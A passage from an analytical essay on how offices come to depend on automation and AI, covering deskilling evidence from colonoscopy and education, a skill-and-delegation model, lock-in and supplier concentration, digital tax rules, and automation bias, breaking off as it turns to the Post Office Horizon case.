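Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The clinics used AI only on some dates, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval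 for this fall of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be small or very large.

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they didn't assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, lists the season and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

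Lack of practice is also a doubtful explanation. After AI arrived, the doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it. Experts who practised that much would probably not lose a fifth of their ability in three months. They may instead have searched the screen less actively because they had become used to a machine pointing things out. If so, a reminder to concentrate might restore more of their performance than retraining would.

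A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

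| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |

The inexperienced doctors detected polyps at a higher rate while the AI was on. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappears in an analysis that accounts for differences between doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This range is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the 0.69 that Budzyń and colleagues estimated, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have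 relied on it.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students had unrestricted use of the AI model GPT-4 during four 90-minute sessions. In a later exam without AI, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who hadn't used it. Students whose version gave hints but not answers showed no such deficit. Because the experiment compared students with each other rather than with their own earlier marks, it is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill than that it makes them lose one they have. It suggests that, for a trainee bookkeeper, the design of the tool matters as much as how often they use it.

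A 2018 review of earlier research by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues shows mixed evidence on whether older office software erodes skill. In some studies, auditors who had used computerised decision aids for years knew less about auditing. Another study found that company-wide planning software caused no loss of skill. One explanation is that people lose skill when software replaces their physical work without giving them any thinking to do in its place. The experiment with hints fits this explanation, and so does AccComp.

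### The model by Park, Kim and Han

*The enrichment paradox*, a March 2026 preprint by Park and colleagues, models the feedback between reliance and skill with two equations, one for people's skill and one for how much work they delegate.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| H | People's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full) |
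| D | The share of the work they delegate to AI, from 0 to 1 |
| t | Time, so that dH/dt and dD/dt are the rates at which skill and delegation change |
| K | The AI's ability, on the same scale as H |
| α | How fast practice builds skill |
| β | How fast unused skill fades |
| ε | A small allowance for learning from nothing, set at 0.01 |
| γ | How strongly people respond when the AI is better than they are |
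| δ | The strength of the pressure to do as others do |
| D̄ | The average delegation in the whole group |

In the equation for skill, the term before the minus sign is learning and the term after it is forgetting. When people delegate more (higher D), they learn more slowly, because they learn only from the work they still do, and they forget faster. Learning also slows as skill (H) approaches 1, because experts have little left to learn, and as it falls toward 0, because learning in the model builds on existing skill.

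In the equation for delegation, people hand over more work when the AI is better than they are (K is greater than H) and when others do too. The factor D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1. Together, the two equations produce a loop like AccComp's, in which delegation lowers skill (H), which widens the gap between K and H and leads to more delegation.

Suppose that people delegate everything, so D = 1. The learning part is then zero, leaving dH/dt = −βH, which has the solution

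H(t) = H₀ × exp(−βt)

where H₀ is the skill they start with. If β is 0.02 a week, then after 12 weeks they have exp(−0.24), or 79 per cent, of their original skill. After a year they have 35 per cent.

The 79 per cent matches the ratio of the two detection rates in the Polish study, 22.4 and 28.4 per cent, because Park and colleagues chose β to reproduce that result, so the match doesn't confirm the model. They chose β in the same way for three other activities. The last column applies each rate to seven years of full delegation, about as long as AccComp used its program.

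| Activity | Reported loss | Period | Fitted β | Skill left after seven years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exams after study with GPT-4 | 17 per cent | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session | depends on the number of sessions |
| Colonoscopy | 21 per cent | 12 weeks | 0.020 a week | less than 0.1 per cent |
| Finding the way, among users of satellite navigation | 30 per cent | 36 months | 0.010 a month | 43 per cent |
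| Flying, among pilots who use autopilot | 38 per cent | 240 months | 0.002 a month | 85 per cent |

After seven years of delegation, an accountant could keep most of their skill or almost none, depending on the rate of skill loss. None of the four rates comes from accounting, and each is based on a single measured loss. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, so the four fits show only that the model can be made to agree with the data, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

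Some of the losses are rough conversions. The figure for pilots is a 38 per cent failure rate on a simulator task, counted as a 38 per cent loss of skill. The figure for navigation, a loss of about 30 per cent, is derived from a correlation between satellite navigation use and spatial memory. For colonoscopy, Park and colleagues describe the use of AI as continuous, but the doctors did almost half of their examinations without it.

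A broader test uses 102 average scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 in PISA, an international assessment of school students. The model uses internet use as a proxy for delegation and accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in scores with only three adjustable numbers. But internet use is a poor measure of how much mathematics students hand over to a machine, and the period overlaps with the pandemic. Park and colleagues accept that the match doesn't establish a cause.

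### The threshold and the value of practice

The model predicts that skill falls suddenly once AI becomes good enough. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people, with random variation, for many values of K. Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90, and 0.05 when K was 0.95. They put the threshold near K = 0.85.

They calculate K for real systems by dividing an AI model's test score by an expert's. Averaged over four tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so on this measure AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. In accounting, K varies by task. On the hard month-end tasks in APEX-Accounting, where the best model met 56 per cent of the criteria and experts about 99 per cent, K would be 0.57. For classifying transactions, it would be 1, the maximum, if the outsourced accountants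 in the Digits test count as the experts. A bookkeeper could therefore be at risk of losing the ability to classify transactions by hand, but in little danger of losing the ability to do hard month-end work.

The threshold also depends heavily on where people start. Everyone in the simulation begins with a skill of about 0.8 and delegates about a tenth of the work. The paper's supplement shows that if people begin with a skill of 0.95 and delegate only 2 per cent, the two equations on their own keep skill close to 1 for every K below 1. The threshold of 0.85 therefore applies to a particular starting point and amount of random variation, and isn't a general limit on how good AI can safely become. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

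They also claim that doing a fifth of the work without AI preserves skill. With K at 0.90, average skill ended at 0.305 under this rule, 92 per cent higher than the 0.159 without it. But people in the simulation start at about 0.8, so they lose more than three fifths of their skill even with one day in five free of AI. Keeping average skill above 0.5 takes two days in five. If the model is right, a little practice slows the loss but still leaves people far from able to take the work back.

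Breakdowns have a similar effect in the simulation, because they force people to practise. Skill ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. This agrees with what happened at AccComp, where the program's reliability was part of the problem. An office still might not be better off with unreliable software, because it would also have to deal with the errors and stoppages.

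### Whether people can relearn a lost skill

Park and colleagues conclude that the loss is almost irreversible, and that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their equation doesn't support this. Suppose people have no skill left and stop using AI altogether, so H starts at 0 and D = 0. The time they need to reach a given skill H is then

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

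With the paper's usual values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, people regain half of full skill after about 92 units of time. The first tenth takes about 50 of those units, because learning is slow until there is some skill to build on. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 units for the same recovery, while another passage gives a recovery time of 77.8.

The paper doesn't specify the length of a unit, but relearning wouldn't take centuries whether a unit is a week or a year. If it is a week, 92 units is less than two years. If it is a year, ten years of full delegation at the usual forgetting rate of 0.03 removes only about a quarter of people's skill, so they have much less to relearn.

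The slow start comes from the model's assumption that people with no skill learn very slowly. The learning term is multiplied by H + ε, and ε is tiny. That might describe someone rediscovering bookkeeping alone, but every trainee bookkeeper starts with no skill and learns from books, teachers and colleagues. AccComp's accountants also learned from a manual, the tax law, training courses and old records. A larger ε represents this kind of help, and Park and colleagues find that raising it to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 77.8 units to 28.

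Relearning the work depends mainly on how many people can still teach it and whether instructions for it survive. Double-entry bookkeeping is in thousands of textbooks, so a society is unlikely to forget it. The details of a firm's price lists or a country's tax forms are easier to lose. Books alone were not enough to teach fixed-asset accounting in Finland, where accountants learn the hard cases through experience.

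The danger is greater if a whole profession changes at once. A single firm can hire consultants or recruit from a competitor, but not if its competitors have also stopped training people. Joona Ruissalo, another of the AccComp researchers, tells Athow that junior employees who mostly evaluate AI output have fewer chances to become experienced. When small businesses use AI instead of hiring, fewer people learn the work. Even then, the loss would take decades, because today's bookkeepers would first have to retire.

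### The case for letting old skills go

Losing a skill can also be a benefit when a machine does the task better, because people can spend their limited time on something else. Few people would want clerks to go back to sorting used tickets by hand, as they did at the Railway Clearing House. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree that firms must let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology, and give the examples of typing replacing handwriting and automatic gears replacing manual ones.

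AccComp's accountants liked the program and pleaded for its functions to return. One complained that fixed assets now took up most of her time. Their manager said automation was "the way to go" because profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin. But he also thought losing the functions had been good for the firm in one respect, because the accountants once again had to understand the figures they reported.

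Whether a skill is worth keeping depends partly on the cost of practice. The firm in the withdrawal cost example would lose $339,000 if its billing system disappeared and nobody could bill by hand. Suppose two clerks paid $30 an hour could prevent almost all of that loss by practising for one eight-hour day a month. This would cost $5,760 a year, which is worthwhile if the chance of losing the system in a given year is above 1.7 per cent. If they needed to practise one day a week, the cost would rise to about $25,000 a year, and the chance would have to be above 7.4 per cent. When a skill fades quickly and the system is unlikely to disappear, the firm should let the skill go and accept the risk.

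Penttinen accepts that accountants shouldn't spend their days typing in invoices, but doubts that they can do only the more advanced work. He argues that people gain insight into a business by working with its details, so someone who has never done the tedious part may be worse at analysing the results. His argument seems more convincing for classifying payments, which teaches a bookkeeper what the firm buys and why, than for adding up columns.

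Park and colleagues raise a different objection by extending their model to two skills. In this version, people who hand one skill to AI and spend all the time saved on the other become slightly more capable overall, but both skills collapse once AI can do both. This result follows from the same equations and assumes that people find no third skill to learn. Accountants have already moved from adding figures to interpreting them, and we can't tell from the model how many more such moves are possible.

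In practice, a skill isn't obsolete while someone still has to answer for the result and has no other way to check it. AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for tax reports that they could no longer check. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that misconduct in tax reporting can lead to a higher tax bill for the company or, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. Nobody needs to calculate depreciation with a pencil, because a spreadsheet can check the sum, but someone still needs to know that the accounts and the tax return can differ, or they won't notice when the entries are missing.

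It is also hard to predict which skills will matter. Penttinen suggests that firms estimate how likely each system is to become unavailable, and how likely a change in the law or in their own plans is to make an old skill necessary again. AccComp's own managers removed its program to simplify their software, even though it hadn't broken down and its supplier hadn't withdrawn it. A firm that considers only technical failure will therefore underestimate how often it may need the old skill.

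## How volumes, rules and connected systems come to require the machine

An office can come to depend on a machine even if its staff still know how to do the work without it. AccComp's accountants had lost the skill of accounting for fixed assets by hand. But a firm whose clerks can all keep books on paper may still be unable to go back, because it has too many transactions, the tax office no longer accepts paper, or its customers' systems can't read paper records.

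In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once it is thoroughly enmeshed in a system. In the passage Carr quotes, he also warned that bringing computers into a complex activity may be "an irreversible commitment". Whether anyone needed the computer in the first place is a historical question, and Weizenbaum thought American institutions had had other options.

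### Weizenbaum's history of the computer

One of Weizenbaum's examples was air defence. The engineer Jay Forrester had told the US Navy that people in an organisation couldn't pass information to each other fast enough for modern air warfare. The blog post *computer power conserves power* (2021) quotes Weizenbaum's response at length. He argued that the armed forces could have given up some kinds of decision, or left them to smaller units closer to the action. The computer let them keep collecting information and making decisions at the centre. Weizenbaum accepted that it had arrived "just in time", but he thought it was in time to save structures that would otherwise have had to change.

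He described a similar pattern in business, where managers often decided to buy a computer on flimsy grounds, then studied their operations to find out what it should do. In many cases they found large improvements that didn't require a computer, but the firm often installed one anyway, for fashion or prestige.

Weizenbaum joined General Electric in 1955 and worked on ERMA, a system that processed cheques for the Bank of America by reading magnetic characters printed along the bottom. *The Limits of Computation* quotes a history of the project by Fisher and McKenney, which reports that Americans wrote four billion cheques a year in 1943 and eight billion in 1952. Bankers expected 14 billion by 1960. A bank that processed cheques by hand and grew at the same rate would have needed 75 per cent more clerks in 1960 than in 1952.

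In the interview *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), Weizenbaum suggested that without the computer the banks might have had to decentralise or divide themselves by region. He called this a "social invention", in contrast to the technical one they adopted. The example isn't convincing, because splitting a bank by region leaves just as many cheques to process and means more of them have to pass between banks. A better example is the giro, which several European countries had used since before the First World War. The payer tells their own bank or post office to move money into the payee's account, so no cheque has to travel back through the system. Clerks ran giros by hand for decades, but they still had to post every payment, so a giro would have postponed the banks' problem and perhaps not solved it.

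### The replies from Stanford

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a hostile review of the book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) listed five main points that McCarthy's draft attributed to him. They concerned the limits of machine reasoning, tasks that computers should not do, the authority of science, and people and institutions McCarthy thought the book condemned. None of the five is the claim that computers become indispensable, so the dispute bears on that claim only indirectly.

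McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), written two days later, contains the most relevant criticism. Weizenbaum had claimed that people could choose to have safe cars, decent television and good public transport instead of the technology they had. McCarthy objected that Weizenbaum gave no argument for this, and that the claim rested on assumptions about technology, economics and what governments may legitimately do. The objection applies equally to the banks. To show that they didn't need computers, Weizenbaum would have had to describe the alternative in detail and estimate its cost.

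Weizenbaum denied that he wanted to return to an earlier age. He wrote in his response that history cannot be reversed, and that he wanted people to recognise what they lose through their commitment to technology and look for ways to lose less.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Bruce Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist, criticised Weizenbaum's advice to renounce projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. Buchanan pointed out that almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport would have unforeseeable effects. He thought programs were more dangerous when poor managers used them than when competent ones did, because competent managers understand the basis of a program's decisions and remain able and willing to override it. He also wanted programs that could show their reasoning.

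This advice is sensible for individual decisions but does less to address dependence. AccComp's program could explain its calculations, but the accountants hardly ever asked it to. A manager who can overrule a program on any one invoice may still have no way to send out ten thousand invoices without it.

### Too much work for the clerks

In the late 1960s, trading on Wall Street grew faster than brokers' back offices could handle the paperwork. A broker who sold shares had to deliver a paper certificate to the buyer's broker, and messengers carried the certificates around lower Manhattan. The company's transfer agent then cancelled the old certificate and issued a new one in the buyer's name. Average trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from about 6 million shares a day in 1965 to about 13 million in 1968. By December 1968, brokers had failed to deliver more than $4 billion of securities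 on time.

The exchange responded by closing on Wednesdays for the second half of 1968 so that clerks could catch up. An example with an invented capacity shows why this helped only slowly. Suppose the back offices can process 11 million shares a day, or 55 million in a five-day week. If investors trade 13 million a day, they trade 65 million a week, and the backlog grows by 10 million. After 12 weeks it is 120 million. With no trading on Wednesdays, investors trade 52 million a week while the offices still process 55 million, so the backlog shrinks by 3 million a week and takes 40 weeks to clear. This assumes investors don't trade more on the other four days.

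More than a hundred brokerage firms failed or merged in the next few years, although falling share prices also contributed. Some firms switched to computers in a hurry and ended up with worse records than before.

The lasting solution was to stop moving the certificates. The exchange started a Central Certificate Service in 1968, and the Depository Trust Company took over its work in 1973. Brokers deposited certificates in a vault, and the depository became the registered owner of the shares on the brokers' behalf. When one broker sold shares to another, the depository lowered the seller's balance and raised the buyer's. London's banks had done much the same with banknotes in 1850.

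The depository was a social invention in Weizenbaum's sense, since it depended on brokers, banks and lawmakers agreeing that an entry in someone else's ledger was as good as a certificate. Clerks could probably have kept that ledger by hand at 1968 volumes. So although a computer was part of the new system, the paperwork crisis shows only that the stock market needed to abandon its old way of doing the work, not that it needed computers in 1968.

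The same market could not go back to clerks today. Americans now trade more than ten billion shares on an ordinary day, over 700 times the New York figure for 1968, and since May 2024 most trades have had to settle by the next business day. Netting, the method the clearing houses used, removes most of the payments, but someone has to record every trade first. Cheap processing is one reason for the growth, as one would expect from Weizenbaum's argument, because investors and their programs now make trades that would never have been worth a clerk's time. The end of fixed commissions in 1975 and the growth of pension and index funds also increased trading.

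An ordinary office can get into the same position even if its clerks remain as skilled as before. In the earlier invoice example, a clerk took six minutes over each invoice, so 1,000 a month took 100 hours. Suppose the firm grows to 20,000 invoices a month after it automates, and keeps two skilled clerks to review the agent's work. Processing them all by hand would take 2,000 hours a month, and the clerks have about 320 between them. They could process 3,200 invoices, or 16 per cent of the total.

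That may still be valuable. If a few hundred large invoices account for most of what the firm owes, the clerks could pay those first and leave the small ones for later. How much the firm needs the machine depends on how much of its volume it can postpone, which it can find out from its own records.

A firm that bills customers weekly only because automation makes it easy could go back to monthly bills and cut the billing work by about three quarters. It can't reduce its number of customers in the same way. How much volume makes a firm dependent on automation therefore depends partly on how much of the extra work anyone would miss.

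### Laws that require digital records

Governments can make software necessary for work that people could easily do on paper. A British plumber with a few dozen jobs a month, for example, could manage the accounts by hand. But since 6 April 2026, the Making Tax Digital programme has required sole traders and landlords with gross income above £50,000 from self-employment and property to keep digital records. They must also send the tax office a summary every quarter through compatible software and file a tax return at the end of the year, which makes five filings a year instead of one.

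Several European countries have passed laws on electronic invoices between businesses. A structured electronic invoice is a file with the seller, the amount and the tax in fixed places, so a program can read it without interpreting a page. A scan or an ordinary PDF sent by email doesn't count as a structured invoice.

| Place | Requirement | Timetable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Digital records and quarterly updates for sole traders and landlords | Above £50,000 from April 2026, above £30,000 from April 2027, above £20,000 from April 2028 |
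| Belgium | Structured invoices between VAT-registered businesses | January 2026 |
| Poland | Invoices through a state system, KSeF | Sales above 200 million złoty from February 2026, most others from April 2026, the smallest from January 2027 |
| France | Structured invoices through approved platforms | All firms to receive them, and larger ones to send them, from September 2026. Smaller ones to send them from September 2027 |
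| Germany | Structured invoices between domestic businesses | All firms to receive them since January 2025. Firms with turnover above €800,000 to send them from 2027, the rest from 2028 |
| European Union | Electronic invoices and reporting for sales between businesses in different member states | July 2030 |

Poland's system does more than set a format for invoices. The seller sends the invoice to the tax authority's system, which checks it and gives it a number, and the buyer collects it from there. Business invoices in Italy have gone through a state system since 2019. In both countries the state has built a central system for a routine administrative task, much as the railways did with their Clearing House, but firms can't opt out of the state systems.

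Governments have good reason to do this, because tax authorities want to find sales that appear in the buyer's books but not in the seller's. When both records of an invoice are in one place, a program can compare them within days. Clerks could also do this, as they did with railway tickets, but they couldn't check every invoice in Poland.

These laws require computers and software, but not AI. British rules allow spreadsheets, as long as a program sends the figures to the tax office. Structured invoices may reduce the need for AI in one part of the work, because ordinary software can read the amount from a structured file, while finding it on a scan takes a person or an AI model. Deciding which account the purchase belongs to still takes judgement.

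The laws could also increase the use of AI by requiring more frequent filing, which gives a small business more work. A business that can't afford a bookkeeper may hand that work to an agent. Digital records are also easier for an agent to use. A plumber with a shoebox of receipts has to type them in before any program can help, while one who already keeps digital records can connect an AI tool in an afternoon.

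A legal requirement is in one respect the easiest source of dependence to remove, because a government can suspend it in a day. If Britain's filing software failed nationwide, the tax office could extend the deadline or accept paper for a quarter. It already exempts people who can't reasonably use digital tools, for reasons such as age, disability or where they live, so it keeps some ability to handle other kinds of returns. But changing the rule wouldn't provide the staff to process millions of paper returns. Once a tax office has dismissed the people who opened envelopes and typed in figures, it needs digital filing to handle the volume, which gives it a reason to keep the rule.

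### The formats that partners use

A large customer, like a law, can make a firm use an automated system. Many supermarkets and manufacturers require suppliers to exchange orders and invoices by electronic data interchange, a set of standard messages that pass directly between firms' computers. The supplier's clerk may be able to write an invoice by hand, but the customer won't process it. A supplier that keeps its manual skills in practice still depends on the system unless the customer also keeps a way to receive paper.

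In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled the effects of increasing returns, where a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. To apply the model to invoice formats, suppose there are two formats, A and B, and two kinds of firm. If nobody else used either format, half the firms would get 10 units of value from A and 7 from B, and the other half would get 7 from A and 10 from B. Each firm already using a format adds one unit to its value for the next firm to choose. Firms choose one at a time, in random order, and stay with their choice. The table shows the choice facing a firm that prefers B.

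| Firms using A | Firms using B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 | B |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 12 | B, by preference |
| 6 | 2 | 13 | 12 | A |

Once A is four firms ahead, even firms that prefer B choose A, so the lead grows and B can never catch up. The reverse happens if B gets four ahead. On average, one format gains a lead of four after only 16 firms have chosen. Economists call this path dependence, because which format wins depends on the order in which firms happen to arrive, as well as on their preferences and the quality of the product.

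In this example the lock-in does little harm, because the formats are equally good and firms benefit from sharing one. Arthur also showed that a worse technology can win. Suppose every firm has the same preferences. A is worth 10 units plus 0.1 for each existing user, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each. The first firm chooses A, since 10 is more than 4, and so does every later one. After 100 firms, A is worth 20 to the next one, but B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it instead.

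### Whether harmful lock-in is common

The economic historian Paul David gave a real example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typewriter makers adopted the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, when the metal arms that struck the paper tended to jam. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented another layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, yet hardly anyone switched.

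Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments were poorly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a more careful test for the US government in 1956, typists who had retrained on Dvorak's keyboard improved less with further practice than typists who got extra training on QWERTY. If Dvorak's layout is only slightly better, or no better, people were right not to switch, and the keyboard is not an example of a bad standard surviving.

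They also argued more generally that if B is worth more in the long run, somebody can make money by getting firms to adopt it. In the second example, B's supplier could pay the first firm 6 units to cover the difference between 10 and 4, pay the second 5.7, and so on. By the time 20 firms had joined, B would be worth as much as A, and the supplier would have paid out 63 units. It could then charge each later firm a little more as B became more valuable, and would recover the 63 units by the forty-first firm. Arthur's model leaves out this possibility because no one in it owns a technology or sets a price.

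In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis asked critics of markets to show more than history's influence on an outcome. They accepted that people sometimes regret choices that were reasonable given what they knew. But they counted an outcome as an economic failure only if a better one had been available at the time and worth what it would have taken to achieve. They argued that nobody had produced a convincing example of such a failure.

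Their criterion is demanding, and it partly depends on what counts as worth the cost. A product's owner can subsidise its early users but has less reason to subsidise an open invoice format that anyone can use for free. Someone also has to provide the 63 units before the 21st firm arrives, and an investor who doubts that it will arrive won't do so. Still, it seems right that a standard's survival doesn't by itself show that it is bad.

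The dispute has limited bearing on dependence, because firms may be unable to bill each other without a particular invoice format even if it was the best one available when they chose it.

### Many choices, few suppliers

A society can end up with a few central suppliers even if nobody wants that. Each office picks the accounting product that suits it, each product's maker rents computers from a cloud provider, and many makers add an AI model from another supplier. Renting is cheaper than building, and the largest providers can spread the cost of data centres and research over the most customers. ADP, an American company that runs payrolls for other firms, added employers one at a time and says it now pays about one in six workers in the United States.

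The research firm Synergy estimated the shares of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures, which is not neutral because it invests in Anthropic, estimated how companies divided their spending on AI models built into their own software.

| | Largest | Second | Third | Top three together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud infrastructure (Synergy) | Amazon, 29 per cent | Microsoft, 20 per cent | Google, 13 per cent | 62 per cent |
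| AI models for business software (Menlo) | Anthropic, 40 per cent | OpenAI, 27 per cent | Google, 21 per cent | 88 per cent |

No supplier in either row had most of the market, and many firms still don't use AI for administration, so on these figures there was no central AI in the sense used here. But when a firm uses several AI tools, its chance of relying on the leading supplier is higher than that supplier's market share. Suppose a firm buys three AI tools from different companies, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of running on the leading supplier's model. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. Market shares by spending are only a rough guide to this, since one large customer can account for a lot of spending. The firm may also not know which model or cloud its tools use until there is an outage.

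Duncan Sabien, in the essay for MIRI, expects further concentration. People generally give their work to the best AI they can find or afford, and most will switch when a better one appears. Each leading laboratory is trying to build a single system that does everything best. If one succeeds, customers will all independently choose it. Sabien allows that the market could instead remain divided among models with different strengths.

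For accounting, the patchwork looks at least as likely for now. The three best models in APEX-Accounting came from different companies and had similar scores. An office with routine invoices has little reason to pay for the best model when a cheaper one can process them. A model would have to be much better or much cheaper to take the whole market.

### AI and the cost of switching

In the same passage, Sabien says that replacing an old system used to mean rebuilding software and laboriously converting old data to new formats, and that AI is getting better at both. If he is right, the case for lock-in is weaker, because a firm that hands its books to AI may find it easier to leave its supplier than a firm with ordinary accounting software did ten years ago.

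Menlo's estimates fit this. They show OpenAI's share of business spending on models falling from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent. A supplier whose customers were locked in wouldn't normally lose so much market share in two years. But spending also grew very quickly in that period, so some of the change came from new customers, whose choices don't show how easily existing ones could leave.

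A firm with ten years of records and 500 entries a month has 60,000 entries to move to a new system. An AI agent can read the old files, work out what each field means, and write a program to convert them. If 99.9 per cent of the entries come through correctly, 60 are wrong. Because the firm already has closed accounts, it can find many of these errors by comparing each account's monthly balances in the two systems. Conversion therefore suits AI better than bookkeeping from scratch, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. The firm would still have to check a sample by hand, because an entry attached to the wrong document would leave every balance unchanged.

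AI can't convert what isn't in the files. The old system may contain an undocumented rule, such as a special way of treating one customer's returns. When AccComp replaced its old program, its accountants couldn't list all the program's functions. An agent that can read the code might have found what they missed, but a supplier that runs its software on its own computers usually doesn't let customers see the code. A newer version of the problem arises with an agent that has learned a firm's habits from years of corrections, because those corrections may be stored in a format that only its supplier can use.

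Suppliers can also deliberately make leaving difficult, with long contracts or charges for copying data out. The European Union's Data Act limits this for cloud services. It has given customers a right to switch since September 2025 and bans switching charges from January 2027. A right to one's data is more useful when an AI program can interpret the data.

AI does less to reduce the other sources of dependence. It can translate an invoice from one format into another, which helps a supplier whose customers use different systems. That should weaken the feedback in Arthur's model, since a firm with a good translator loses little by choosing the less popular format. If each existing user adds only 0.2 units to a format's value instead of one, a format needs a lead of 16 firms before everyone follows it, and the average number of firms that choose before this happens rises from 16 to 256. But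 a firm with a translator still can't send paper where the law or the customer requires a file, and two clerks still can't handle 20,000 invoices.

Cheaper switching could even increase market concentration. When moving was expensive, many firms stayed with an adequate product, which kept several suppliers in business. If firms can move in a weekend, a small difference in quality or price may draw most of them to the same supplier. They would be less locked in than before, but a failure of that supplier's system would affect them all, and rival suppliers might not have enough computers to take them all at once.

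A firm that can switch between AI suppliers still can't necessarily work without AI. The firm with two clerks and 20,000 invoices could change supplier every year and still be able to process only 16 per cent of its invoices by hand. This may not matter for most purposes, just as few firms worry about needing electricity as long as they can buy it reliably. A second AI supplier helps if the first raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but not if a cloud service they both use fails, or if a fault or a new law affects AI systems in general.

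## What happens when wrong automated accounts are believed

An office can also depend on a system to know what happened. If the system holds the only detailed record of who paid whom, nobody can show that the record is wrong without help from whoever runs the system. Withdrawal cost measures the loss when a system goes away, so it doesn't capture the harm this dependence does while the system is in use. Public bodies in Britain and Australia trusted automated accounts that showed false debts, and left the supposed debtors to disprove them.

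### Automation bias

Trusting a machine that is usually right is often sensible. It becomes automation bias when someone has better evidence available and ignores it or doesn't look at it.

For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students through a simulated flying task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to events. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those working from the gauges alone. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

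Training doesn't seem to eliminate automation bias. In a related experiment from 1998, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. The other instruments looked normal, but every pilot who got the warning shut down the engine. About two thirds later remembered other signs of fire that weren't there, so witnesses who recall that the facts agreed with the computer may be mistaken.

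Language models make the problem harder because their errors may lack the visible signs of a fault, such as the flicker of a broken gauge. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these models state invented material in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, so errors are difficult to spot.

Experiments with language models have found similar effects. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business case in which the spreadsheet suggested an answer that the interview notes showed to be wrong. About 84 per cent of those working without AI got the case right, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those using GPT-4. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors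 who received sound AI advice scored about 85 per cent on diagnosis, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent. The trial was small, and checking invoices is a different task from diagnosis, but the doctors knew the advice could be wrong and could have overruled it.

### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most British Post Office branches. From 1999, the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and compared the count with Horizon's figure. If the count was lower, the Post Office treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt.

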